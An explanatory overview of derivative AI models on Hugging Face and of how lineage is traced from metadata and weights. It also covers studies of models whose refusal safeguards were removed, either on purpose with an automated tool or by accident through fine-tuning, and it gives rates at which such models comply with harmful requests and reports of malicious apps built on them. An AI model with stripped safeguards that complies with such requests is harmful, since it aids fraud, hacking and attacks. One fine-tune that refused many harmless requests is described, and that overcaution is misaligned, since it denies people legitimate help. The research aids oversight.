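# Derivative AI models on model hubs: fine-tunes, merges and removed safeguards

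## Derivative models and how a hub records them

A derivative AI model is one that someone has made by altering an existing model's weights instead of training a new model. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model gives useful output. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run, change and republish. The model that a derivative starts from is its base model, or parent. The models derived from a base model are its children and later descendants, and the network linking them is its family tree. Derivatives matter for safety because a developer's work on making a model refuse dangerous requests is stored in the weights, so anyone who can change the weights can alter that work too.

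People share open-weight models through model hubs, the largest public one being Hugging Face. Each model there has its own repository, which is a folder of files with a web page. The folder normally holds the weights and a small configuration file describing the model's layout. It often also holds a page of documentation called the model card.

Hugging Face is growing fast. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) put the total at 2.9 million in July 2026. NVIDIA's chief executive, Huang (2026), reported more than 3 million models and more than 18 million users by September in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, the post announcing the purchase agreement. The counter on the hub's *Models* page stood at 3,192,960 in late October.

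Most of these repositories are rarely downloaded. In Hugging Face's summer 2026 survey, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻. A search for a model's descendants therefore covers an enormous number of repositories, few of which reach many people. A popular base model can still have many descendants. More than 170,000 models derive from Qwen, the series made by the Chinese company Alibaba, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a news report on the hub's autumn survey.

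### Four kinds of derivative

**Fine-tunes.** Fine-tuning a model means training it further on new data. The modifier runs the model on examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats. This produces a complete new set of weights, normally with the same size and layout as the parent's. The child keeps most of what the parent learned. The weights change so little that Bin Adil and Aamir, who built a tool for detecting parentage, can usually identify the parent from the weights alone.

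Memory is the main constraint on full fine-tuning. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its current adjustment, and twelve for the running records that the training software keeps. A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs about 112 gigabytes before it has processed any text, more than many data-centre chips hold. The run can be short, however, because a fine-tune may use a few thousand examples, while original training covers trillions of word fragments.

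**Adapters.** An adapter avoids most of that expense by leaving the parent's weights unchanged. The modifier trains a small file of extra weights, which the user loads together with the base model. In the most common design, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), each large grid of weights *W* gets a correction that is the product of two thin grids, *U* and *V*, so the model computes with *W* + *UV*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *U* and *V* are 16 numbers wide, they contain 131,072 numbers in total, or 0.8% as many. Training needs adjustments and running records only for those numbers, so an adapter for a mid-sized model can be trained on a single good graphics card. The adapter is useless without its base and inherits everything from it, though the two together can behave quite differently from the base alone. Its maker can also add the correction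 to *W* permanently and publish the full-sized result, which looks like any other fine-tune.

**Merges.** A merge combines the weights of two or more models, usually fine-tunes of one shared base. Suppose two people have fine-tuned a base *B* and obtained *W*₁ and *W*₂. Subtracting *B* from each leaves the change that each training run made, and a method known as task arithmetic adds scaled versions of those changes back to the base:

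*W* = *B* + λ₁(*W*₁ − *B*) + λ₂(*W*₂ − *B*)

With both λs at one half, this is the plain average of the two fine-tunes. Bin Adil and Aamir note that every mainstream method produces a combination of this kind or close to it. The merge inherits from all its parents in known proportions, but those proportions don't determine how it will behave, so someone has to test it. The arithmetic needs no training data and can run on an ordinary computer. Trying many recipes and keeping the best takes more computation, as in the evolutionary search behind the models of *Darwin Family* (2026), but still involves no training. Laufer and colleagues found merges considerably rarer than the other kinds of derivative. Merges also complicate the record because each has several parents, so a hub can't record their ancestry as a simple family tree.

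**Quantizations.** Developers commonly publish each weight as a 16-bit number. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits, often about four, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Bin Adil and Aamir give the example of a 7-billion-weight model from the French company Mistral, whose file shrinks from roughly 15 gigabytes at full precision to 4.4. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of weights point in exactly the same direction, the quantized copy scored 0.998 against its parent, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. Simple methods of quantization need no training and can run on a home computer.

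Because quantizing takes little compute, people often do it to models they did not make. Hugging Face advises putting quantized versions in a separate repository, and a good deal of the hub consists of existing models republished in another format, often by someone with no connection to the original developer. These copies can get more downloads than the originals. By April 2026, the official *Darwin Family* files had about 33,000 downloads, while other people's versions had about 64,000.

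The pattern does not hold across the whole hub. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes only 4% of downloads to quantized models, compared with 21% to fine-tunes and 16% to models whose makers continued the original type of training on more text. Model size is probably part of the reason. According to 华尔街见闻, models with under a billion weights account for 83% of downloads among models of known size, and these run on modest hardware without quantization. But most people who want to run larger language models at home may well have a repackaged copy.

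### Safeguards in the weights, filters around them

A commercial chatbot may decline a request because its developer trained the model to refuse or because the company hosting the model runs filters. Filters are separate programs that inspect requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user, and can block either. Here, "safeguards" means the trained tendency to refuse, which exists only as a pattern in the model's weights.

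Downloading a model's weights copies its trained tendency to refuse some requests, but not the filters that run on the hosting company's servers. Later changes to the weights can remove that tendency, either on purpose or by accident during ordinary fine-tuning. A developer can publish a filter with the model, but as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, disabling it is trivial for users who hold the model, since they can choose not to run it. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add its own filters, but these protect only that company's service.

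Developers also lose the ability to withdraw a model once its weights are public. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Deleting the official repository would make the model harder to find, but every existing copy would still work and its owners could keep sharing it.

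The developer also cannot see what people do with the model. A company that serves a model from its own machines can verify who its customers are, look for misuse and close accounts, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model gets download statistics. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* gives paying organisations a daily download count for each of their repositories. Enterprise Plus customers also get a log of individual download requests, which records the time, the country and region, and a scrambled code in place of the user's name or address. The code shows when the same user returns but does not identify them. The log does not record what happens after the download, and it covers only the organisation's own repositories, so it omits downloads of repackaged copies that other people publish.

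### What the hub records and what it leaves unchecked

Someone tracing a model's descendants starts from the public record. Most of that record comes from a short block of structured data that the uploader fills in at the top of the model card.

The most important entry for this purpose is `base_model`, which names the declared parent. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* guide, the uploader enters the identifier of one model, or of several for a merge. The hub's software then labels the relation as a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantization, and the uploader can override the label. The site uses the entry to link the child's page to the parent's and to let visitors list a model's derivatives. Some uploading software writes metadata automatically, so an entry may not be a person's deliberate statement. Bin Adil and Aamir describe the field as optional and unverified, and more than 60%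 of models have no documented parent.

The uploader also enters the licence. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the child's licence differed from the parent's in 15% of them, mostly changing from restrictive terms to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, restricts certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. When a child of a Gemma model has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such terms. Some of these changes may breach the parent's licence, but the models are on the hub anyway. A derivative's licence is therefore weak evidence of what its maker had the right to do.

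Tags are even less restricted than the other entries. The site computes most tags from those entries, but uploaders can add any word they like. Uploaders also decide whether to add the `not-for-all-audiences` tag, which shows visitors a warning they can click through to reach the page.

The model card should supply what the structured fields leave out, including a model's limitations and the data behind it. Hugging Face recommends a card but does not require one. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of the models in their data had a card, with a median length of 238 words. A derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards with wording that indicates automatic generation. Hugging Face's guide has no dedicated field for whether a model still refuses harmful requests. An uploader could report this under evaluation results, which uploaders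 also provide themselves.

The hub itself records two entries, the creation date and the download count. The creation date is reliable for models uploaded after 2 March 2022, when tracking began; every older model has that date. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the download count is the number of requests for certain files, by default the configuration file, including requests that only check a file's details without fetching it. One user's automated test that reloads a model every night can therefore add thirty downloads a month. For GGUF, a format popular for running quantized models on personal computers, every file counts, so one person who copies a whole repository containing ten versions of a model adds ten downloads. This probably inflates the counts for repackaged copies somewhat, including copies of the *Darwin Family* models, although Hugging Face notes that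 most people download a single GGUF file.

### A worked example: IBM's Granite 3.1

Laufer and colleagues used the declared parents to draw family trees of models. One tree begins with Granite 3.1, a language model that IBM published on the hub. It spans five generations and contains IBM's original and 146 derivatives, many of them by outside developers.

The original has 18 children: 5 fine-tunes and 13 quantizations. None of the quantizations has descendants, which is typical because people usually quantize a model to run it and tend to start further training from a full-precision version. Three of the fine-tunes have no descendants either. The other 128 models in the tree all descend from the remaining two fine-tunes, one of which has many more descendants than the other.

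A person who checked only the original's direct children would find 18 of its 146 derivatives, about one in eight. To find the rest, they would have to open each child, look for its children, and continue until no more appeared. This works only if every link is recorded. If the maker of the more prolific fine-tune had left `base_model` blank, most of those 128 models would have been missing from Granite's tree and would have looked like a separate family originating with that fine-tune. Other branches may be missing for the same reason. Laufer and colleagues could count only the relationships that the hub had on record, so the figure of 147 is a minimum.

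## Tracing a model's descendants

Declared parents are a starting point for tracing a model's descendants, but many links are missing and some are false. Comparing the models' weights can often recover the missing links.

### Family trees from declared parents

In August 2025, Laufer and colleagues mapped the declared parent-child links across the whole hub. They requested the record of every public model, fetched the model cards one at a time, and linked each model to any parent it declared. They found 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tune, plus links for adapters, merges and quantizations.

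Most of the resulting trees are wide and shallow. One model has many children, and few of them have children of their own. Some chains, however, run to nearly 40 generations. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) mapped about 63,000 models and found a similar shape, with 79% of models belonging to groups of siblings that had no children. Language models formed the deepest part of the map, and merges were about 35 times more common among them than among vision models. Checking only a model's direct children therefore finds most of a typical family but can miss most of a language-model family like Granite 3.1's.

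Laufer and colleagues also compared the metadata of related models. They turned each record into a list of word counts, gave rarer words more weight, and measured how closely the lists matched. Fine-tunes from the same tree resembled each other more than random pairs did. Siblings also resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, although random changes should have left each child closer to its parent than to its siblings. Laufer and colleagues conclude that people who fine-tune a model tend to change the same things in the same direction. Part of the effect may arise because siblings share a tag naming their parent, and the parent lacks that tag.

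To follow a single trait, such as language or licence, they defined a mutation rate. If *P* is the set of values that the parent lists and *C* is the child's set, the rate for that link is

*m* = 1 − (number of values in both *P* and *C*) / (number of values in either)

Suppose the parent lists languages A, B and C, and the child lists B, C and D. They share two of the four languages, so the rate is 1 − 2/4 = 1/2. For a trait with only one value, such as the licence, the rate is 0 if parent and child match and 1 if they differ. The rate for the hub is the average over all links.

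For licences, that rate was about 15%. Laufer and colleagues looked for the ordering of the 20 most common licences that best fitted the direction of these changes. The ordering they found fitted 84% of them, whereas even the best ordering would fit only about half if the changes were random. It runs broadly from restrictive terms, such as those of Gemma and Llama, to permissive licences and "copyleft" ones, which let people reuse a work if they pass on the same freedoms.

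The task label also differed in 23% of links, and children tended to list fewer languages than their parents, often only English. Filtering by licence, task or language will therefore miss many descendants. Model cards also become less useful with each generation. Phrases indicating that a card was generated automatically appeared only in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters, probably because common training software writes them.

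None of these figures measures safety, because Laufer and colleagues read what uploaders and the hub had recorded and did not run the models. Their trees show which models may have inherited a parent's safeguards, but testing is needed to check whether those safeguards still work.

### Weighting the tree by downloads

A family tree gives a fine-tune that nobody uses the same weight as one with a million users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* corrects for this with Hugging Face's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts each user at most once a day, which measures use better than the public counter does. It also drops models with fewer than 200 downloads, which make up more than half of the hub's models but only 2.4% of its downloads.

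Annotators then researched 2,875 of the most popular models by hand, consulting papers and code repositories where the hub's fields were incomplete. These models account for about half of all downloads. Only 7% of downloads went to models produced by two or more rounds of derivation, so few people probably use models from very long chains. This is uncertain, though, because the sample omits less popular models, which probably include most of those from very long chains.

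The picture also depends heavily on the year. The table shows the share of downloads that went to models made with each method.

| Method | 2022 and earlier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Adapters and similar light fine-tuning | 0.7% | 6.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Merging | 0.0% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The same study's 4% share for quantized models probably pools all years, and so understates their current importance. Three organisations that mainly convert other people's models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of downloads in the most recent year. Popular repackaged copies are therefore worth checking early when time is limited, even though they rarely have descendants.

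If someone downloads a quantized copy of a fine-tune of Qwen, the download can count towards the copy or towards Qwen. *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses both methods for different purposes. A developer who wants to know how far a model has spread needs the total for the whole family, and every missing link between a model and its parent makes that total too low.

### Missing and false declarations

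Estimates of how many parent links are missing vary. Bin Adil and Aamir report that more than 60% of models have no documented parent, citing Horwitz and colleagues. Horwitz and colleagues, however, give that figure for models with no documentation at all, and write that fewer than 30% of models name a parent, which would leave more than 70% without one. Their figure for undocumented models is also hard to reconcile with Laufer and colleagues' finding that 67% of models have a card. I trust the exact percentages less than the broad conclusion that most models name no parent.

 

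A blank field also doesn't always mean a missing link, because some of these models have no parent: their makers trained them from scratch.

When a derivative's base model isn't recorded, the easiest way to identify it is to read the rest of the repository. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a test on 2,055 derivatives with known base models, mostly fine-tunes. The test data left out the structured block at the top of each card, which may contain the `base_model` entry. A simple program listed the model names in the remaining text in order of appearance. The correct base was on the list in 54.3% of cases and almost always came first. A more complex method, which learned from the pattern of links between repositories, ranked the correct base first in 44% of cases.

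The configuration file may also name the model from which training started. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) uses both this file and the model card, and treats any name it finds as a candidate to check. This caution is sensible because software sometimes fills in the entry with a location that matches no public repository. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) found that practitioners rarely trace lineage in a structured way, and that the evidence is scattered across Hugging Face, the code-sharing site GitHub and academic papers.

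Reading the documentation doesn't help if the documentation is false. Bin Adil and Aamir describe several disputes that outsiders had to investigate from the weights. In July 2025, for example, an anonymous group argued that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which Huawei denied. The group measured how widely the weights in each layer spread around their average, and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. People argued for days about what that number meant, until someone compared it with the scores of unrelated models, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

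### Comparing the weights

Training from scratch starts with random numbers. Two models that developers train separately therefore end up with very different weights, even if they have the same layout and learn from the same data. A fine-tune, by contrast, stays close to its parent. If *x* and *y* are lists of weights from the same positions in two models, one can compare them with the cosine similarity:

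cos(*x*, *y*) = (*x* · *y*) / (|*x*| |*y*|)

This is close to 1 for a parent and its fine-tune, and close to 0 for unrelated models.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, applies this idea without downloading whole models. It first reads the index at the start of a model's file, which gives the location of each grid of weights. From each grid it samples, it then fetches 32 short runs totaling about half a million weights, always from the same positions. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of 15 gigabytes, which takes about two minutes on a laptop.

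The tool calculates the probability that the two models are related from the cosine similarity and three other measurements: the spread of the weights in each layer, the small lists of numbers that rescale signals between layers, and the singular values of the grids, which describe how strongly each grid stretches its input in different directions. It reports a match at 0.90 or above and calls anything between 0.50 and 0.90 unresolved. Bin Adil and Aamir chose a high threshold because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed link.

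The tool was tested on 15 models from the hub whose developers had documented their origins. It compared each model with eight possible parents. Two unusual models were left out of the scoring. For all 13 others, the tool ranked the correct parent first, with probabilities of at least 0.94. It produced no false matches in 107 comparisons between models from different families, where the highest probability was 0.66.

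These results are good, but the test was small. Even if the 107 comparisons were independent, a tool with a true error rate of almost 3% could pass all of them by luck. At that rate, a scan of 100,000 unrelated models would produce nearly 3,000 false links. The "parent" the tool identifies may also be a more distant ancestor, because its reference collection consists of 37 foundation models, the general-purpose models at the root of most family trees. The tool can place an undeclared derivative in the right tree, but finding the immediate parent requires further comparisons with other models in that tree.

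### Recovering the recipe of a merge

For a merge, the useful question is how much each parent contributed. Since a merge is roughly a weighted sum of its parents, the same proportions should hold in a sample of the weights. If *y* is the sample from the merge, and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are samples from the candidate parents, then

*y* ≈ α₁*x*₁ + α₂*x*₂ + …, where α₁ + α₂ + … = 1

The method of least squares finds the proportions that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the two sides.

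Requiring the proportions to sum to one makes the problem solvable. The parents are usually fine-tunes of the same base, so their weights are nearly identical, and without this requirement the estimates are mostly noise. With it, one can include the base *x*₀ among the candidates and subtract it from both sides:

*y* − *x*₀ ≈ α₁(*x*₁ − *x*₀) + α₂(*x*₂ − *x*₀) + …

Subtracting the base model's weights leaves only the changes that each fine-tune made, and separate training runs tend to change the weights in very different directions. In a simplified example where each model has two weights, the base is (10, 10), fine-tune A is (11, 10), fine-tune B is (10, 12) and the merge is (10.6, 10.8). After subtracting the base, A's change is (1, 0), B's is (0, 2) and the merge's is (0.6, 0.8), so the merge must be 60% A and 40% B.

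Bin Adil and Aamir tried this on Monarch-7B, a merge of three fine-tunes whose maker had published the proportions as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. They recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, but the tool still labelled the result ambiguous. It reports a merge only if the mixture leaves at least 30% less error than the best single parent, and here the reduction was 22%. The merging method had randomly discarded some of each parent's changes, which added noise, and two of the parents had changed in almost the same direction. Lowering the threshold enough to catch this merge would cause false alarms, because an ordinary fine-tune with one parent can reach about 25%.

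The method also depends on having the true parent among the candidates. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B, and when Monarch-7B was a candidate, the fit gave it a proportion of 1.000. When the candidates included grandparents but not the true parent, one grandparent got 0.44. That number reflected shared ancestry and didn't show how the model was made.

### Where comparing weights breaks down

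The tool can still find the parent of a heavily quantized model, but it can't reliably tell a quantized copy from a fine-tune, because rounding weights to about four bits or fewer changes them about as much as light fine-tuning does. It also can't unpack some compressed formats. Changing the number of layers can keep the tool from finding the parent at all. It found no match for a model whose maker had expanded it from 32 layers to 48.

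A model's origins are harder to trace when someone has deliberately disguised it. Its weights can be rewritten so that it gives the same answers but no longer resembles the original in a direct comparison. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) introduces a relatedness score that simple disguises of this kind do not affect. Three known descendants of Meta's Llama-2 scored 0.996, 0.995 and 0.336 against it, the lowest being CodeLlama, which had gone through extensive further training. Seven independently trained models with similar layouts all scored 0.0004 or less. The method only works on models with the same number of layers and the same internal width. In small test networks, an attacker who targeted the score itself could also lower it to the level of unrelated models, with a 1.5% loss in performance.

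*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) presents a test that can compare models of different sizes. It measures the overall magnitude of the weights in each layer, stretches the two models' profiles to the same length, and calculates the correlation between them. In experiments on more than 110 pairs of models, the test separated independent models from members of the same series, and both from models with a shared base. Earlier weight tests often confused independent models with members of one series. A match within a series doesn't show that one model descends from the other, however. The 3-billion and 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5 have similar profiles because Alibaba built them in similar ways.

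Most similarity scores also can't show which of two models is the parent, though creation dates on the hub often can. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) infer the direction using only the probabilities that models assign to given texts. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability of that task's training examples, and later descendants tend to keep some of the increase. Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model on mathematics and then fine-tunes the result on translation. The final model has improved only on translation compared with its parent, but on both tasks compared with the base. Ogawa and colleagues therefore score each possible parent by taking the largest improvement on any task and subtracting either the second-largest improvement or the largest decline, whichever is bigger. They then choose the tree with the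 highest total score.

Ogawa and colleagues tested this method on 25 small trees they had built. It identified the correct parent 74% of the time when they had the original training examples, and 56% of the time when they had only similar ones. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time in most of the trees. The method needs a complete set of models and a list of the tasks, and it can't handle merges. When they used the weights instead, they could identify every link in the trees from the distances between models, but not which model in each pair was the parent. The first method is therefore most useful for models that people can query but not download.

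Sometimes the supposed parent has already been named, as when a developer claims credit for a popular model by saying that it descends from theirs. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for such claims. The test subtracts the child's weights from the supposed parent's and adds the difference to the weights that the parent had before training, to produce a third model. If the claim is true, the responses of the child and the third model should together account for the parent's responses. The test requires the parent's starting weights and a set of test inputs, so it suits a formal dispute better than a search of the whole hub.

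Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new "student" model to imitate the answers of a "teacher". The student starts from its own random weights and inherits none of the teacher's, so it isn't a derivative in the sense of sharing weights, but it may still learn some of the teacher's behaviour. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, distilled students scored about 0.002, no higher than unrelated models, even though distillation had made their answers more like their teachers'. Comparing a student's answers with a teacher's can suggest a connection, but models that learned from similar data may also answer alike.

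## Finding derivatives whose safeguards are weakened or gone

Further training or direct editing of the weights can suppress a derivative's inherited tendency to refuse requests. People who do this on purpose usually say so in the model's name or tags, because they want others to find it. Searching names and tags therefore finds many of these models, but models that lost their safeguards by accident have no such label, so finding them requires testing.

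### Why the counts of stripped models disagree

Published counts of uncensored models and related repositories on Hugging Face range from 3,471 to 12,360. Both figures come from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs. The lower figure covers models whose publishers removed the safeguards themselves, and the higher one adds related copies, merges and datasets. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counted 8,608 repositories, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 11,598. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported more than 6,500.

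| Count | Source | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,471 | 10a Labs | Original stripped models | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| Over 6,500 | Stokel-Walker | Models with any of three tags | On the hub in July 2026 |
| 8,608 | Sokhansanj | Text-model repositories matching search terms, including copies | Up to 9 September 2025 |
| 11,598 | Lin and colleagues | Text models judged to lack safeguards, including copies | Up to 1 July 2025 |
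| 12,360 | 10a Labs | Originals, copies, merges and datasets | January 2024 to early March 2026 |

The lowest figure is the best guide to how often people remove safeguards from models, while the highest is closer to the number of pages an investigator would have to check.

Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", "unlock" and "unsafe" as well as "uncensored", so the results may include role-play models with intact safeguards. More than half of the repositories contained GGUF files, a format common among repackaged copies. The repositories had 43.1 million downloads in total, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single popular Qwen model.

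Lin and colleagues' list includes models that never had safeguards. The most downloaded entry, with nearly 20 million downloads, is the original Mistral 7B, which its maker released without moderation mechanisms. The list's download totals are therefore a poor measure of demand for models whose safeguards were removed. About three quarters of the entries are compressed copies.

Stokel-Walker's count includes only models whose uploaders chose one of three tags. 10a Labs had found almost twice as many model repositories four months earlier, so a search by tag probably misses a large share. Counts by tag are also hard to compare with each other. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May 2026, reports over 6,000 models with one label, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker's count covers two more labels and came two months later, but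 it is only about 500 higher, so the two counts probably used different searches.

Lin and colleagues also looked for models whose pages don't mention missing safeguards. They linked 17,104 candidates to their declared parents and training datasets, labelled 2,436 of them from their documentation, and trained a neural network to classify the rest. The network combines a model's description with those of the models and datasets linked to it, so it can flag a model with an uninformative card if the parent is known to have had its safeguards removed. It classified 98.9% of the labelled models correctly, compared with 74.2% for keyword matching. That test was probably easier than real use, because the labels came from the same documentation that the network reads. The network also loses much of the evidence it needs when a model's parent is undeclared.

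### Originals and their copies

10a Labs searched the hub with 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and reviewed everything 15 prolific publishers had uploaded. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 results and classified 30% as irrelevant. The rest were 3,471 originals, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets. Nobody checked a sample of these classifications by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

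Over the 22 months to October 2025, people published about 89 newly stripped models a month. A free tool then automated the removal of safeguards, and people published about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of accounts that had published an original stripped model grew from roughly 640 to 1,055. Sokhansanj's data, which end just before this increase, had shown growth slowing.

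The tool may not explain the whole rise. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, which leaves about 155 a month not attributed to it, still well above the earlier average. Some of those may also have been made with the tool, since 38% of all originals had no record of which specific tool was used.

Most copies come from people other than the original publishers. Only 24% of the accounts that publish originals also repackage models, and three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 copies. One of those three mostly converts ordinary models, and models with their safeguards removed make up 6% of its output.

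10a Labs reports an average of 2.4 copies per original, but the distribution is very uneven. One publisher's 192 originals have about 1,800 copies, an average of 9.4 each. The other 3,279 originals have about 6,360 copies, an average of 1.9 each, and many probably have none. An investigator who finds a stripped model from a popular publisher can expect several copies of it under other accounts.

### What people build with stripped models

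10a Labs also searched GitHub for applications that use, recommend or default to a stripped model. It found 1,643, and its classifier rated 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards. The others could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. General chatbots made up 37% of all the applications, and document-processing tools made up 16%.

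Lin and colleagues had found a much lower share. Two security professionals reviewed 229 GitHub applications built on models without safeguards and judged 14 of them, or 6%, to be malicious. All 14 offered "not safe for work" role-play or storytelling, a category that includes sexual content and a chatbot that imitates Hitler. The two studies used different samples and definitions, and only Lin and colleagues had people check the classifications, so the 25% is a rough figure.

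Lin and colleagues also looked for evidence of criminal use in web services and underground forums. They identified 52 web applications running on open models without safeguards, partly by monitoring network traffic. Of these, 37 offered "not safe for work" role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. On three forums they found 32 listings involving such models. Most of the listings promoted applications, and in the rest experienced users advised others on building their own.

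These cases confirm that criminals use such models but don't show how often, since nobody can observe what people run on their own computers. Michigan Public describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research an attack. It also reports legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research.

### Testing stripped models

A model's label shows only what its publisher intended, so Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones on 50 harmful requests. The requests covered subjects such as fraud, disinformation and evading regulations, and nearly all were plain questions without tricks to get around a refusal. The average unsafe compliance rate, which counts partial as well as full answers, was 19.2% for the unmodified models and 80.0% for the modified ones. For the modified models, 10a Labs quotes the figure from the study's preprint, 74.1%.

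The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but individual models varied a lot. One unmodified model, which DeepSeek had made by further training a Qwen model, complied with 39% of requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. Sokhansanj did not pick the 20 modified models at random, but selected them from different model families and favoured large and recent models that could run locally, so the 80% figure is not an estimate for all 8,608 repositories.

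The choice of AI model used as the judge can also change the result. Sokhansanj labelled 300 responses by hand and asked several AI models whether each response complied with the request. GPT-5, which supplied the final scores, matched the human labels 99.7% of the time, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B matched them only 68.3% of the time.

Lin and colleagues found a similar gap using different requests and a simpler method, searching each response for common refusal phrases. Models they had identified as lacking safeguards answered 69.3% of 55 harmful requests without refusing, compared with 23.1% for models with safeguards.

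### What quantization and merging do to refusal

Quantized copies of models whose safeguards were removed usually lack those safeguards too. Lin and colleagues found that 12 such copies answered 68.1% of harmful requests, compared with 71.9% for their parent models. With so few models, the four-point gap could easily be due to chance. Sokhansanj likewise found no systematic link between quantization and compliance, and the second most compliant model in that test was a 5-bit copy.

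Lin and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle whether quantization damages intact safeguards, because the parent models already lacked safeguards. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Kumar and others in which 2-bit quantization left models more vulnerable than 4-bit or 8-bit quantization did. Very heavily compressed copies of a model therefore need their own safety test, even if the original passed.

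Merges are less predictable. Across Lin and colleagues' sample of 12, merges answered 65.8% of harmful requests, compared with 62.5% for their parents. One merge fell between its parents, answering 58.2% when they answered 85.5% and 47.3%. But the most compliant model in Sokhansanj's test was a merge, which complied more often than a parent whose safeguards had been removed.

### Accidental loss

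Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on four routine tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic, using 9,000 examples for each. The average unsafe compliance rate rose from 32.2% to 39.9%. It rose by only about half a point for GLM-4-9B, but by 13 points for Qwen3-1.7B.

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on general-purpose questions and answers, using versions of the datasets that omitted anything about safety. Compliance with harmful requests rose substantially in every case. It rose much less when they trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, which suggests that new content causes most of the increase, rather than the training process itself. Although they describe both starting models as instruction-tuned, their links lead to the versions released before instruction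 training, which probably already had weaker safeguards.

These experiments show that safeguards are sometimes lost by accident, but not how common this is on the hub. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested public derivatives. They scored each model's safety from 0 to 100, with higher scores for complying with fewer harmful requests, and compared the result with the score of the instruction-trained original.

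Eight models related to Llama 3.2 1B scored 4.9 points lower than the original on average. But one of the eight is Meta's own version without instruction training, which scored 17.5 points lower. The other seven scored 3.1 points lower on average, and much of that drop comes from one fine-tune that scored 14.2 points lower.

Four fine-tunes of Qwen3-1.7B showed no average loss in safety score, but only because large changes cancelled out. One lost 13.5 points and another gained 18.5. The one that gained also refused far more harmless requests, so its higher score may reflect a general reluctance to answer rather than better judgement about which requests are dangerous.

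Han and Takahashi favoured models with good documentation and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so these averages don't estimate how much safety a typical fine-tune loses. The individual results are more useful. One Llama derivative labelled as having its safeguards removed lost only 1.9 points, a smaller loss than five of the other seven models in its group had. The removal may have largely failed, and the test may have hidden some of the loss because every model was told to refuse unsafe requests. A search by label would have flagged this model and probably missed the fine-tune that lost 14.2 points.

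Small losses are hard to measure. Fraser and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning recipe with different random seeds, the numbers that control the random parts of training. In the most extreme case, the models' harmful compliance rates ranged from 73% to 82%. That nine-point spread is larger than the average loss in either Wang and colleagues' experiments or Han and Takahashi's audit. Scores also varied when Fraser and colleagues tested the same model repeatedly.

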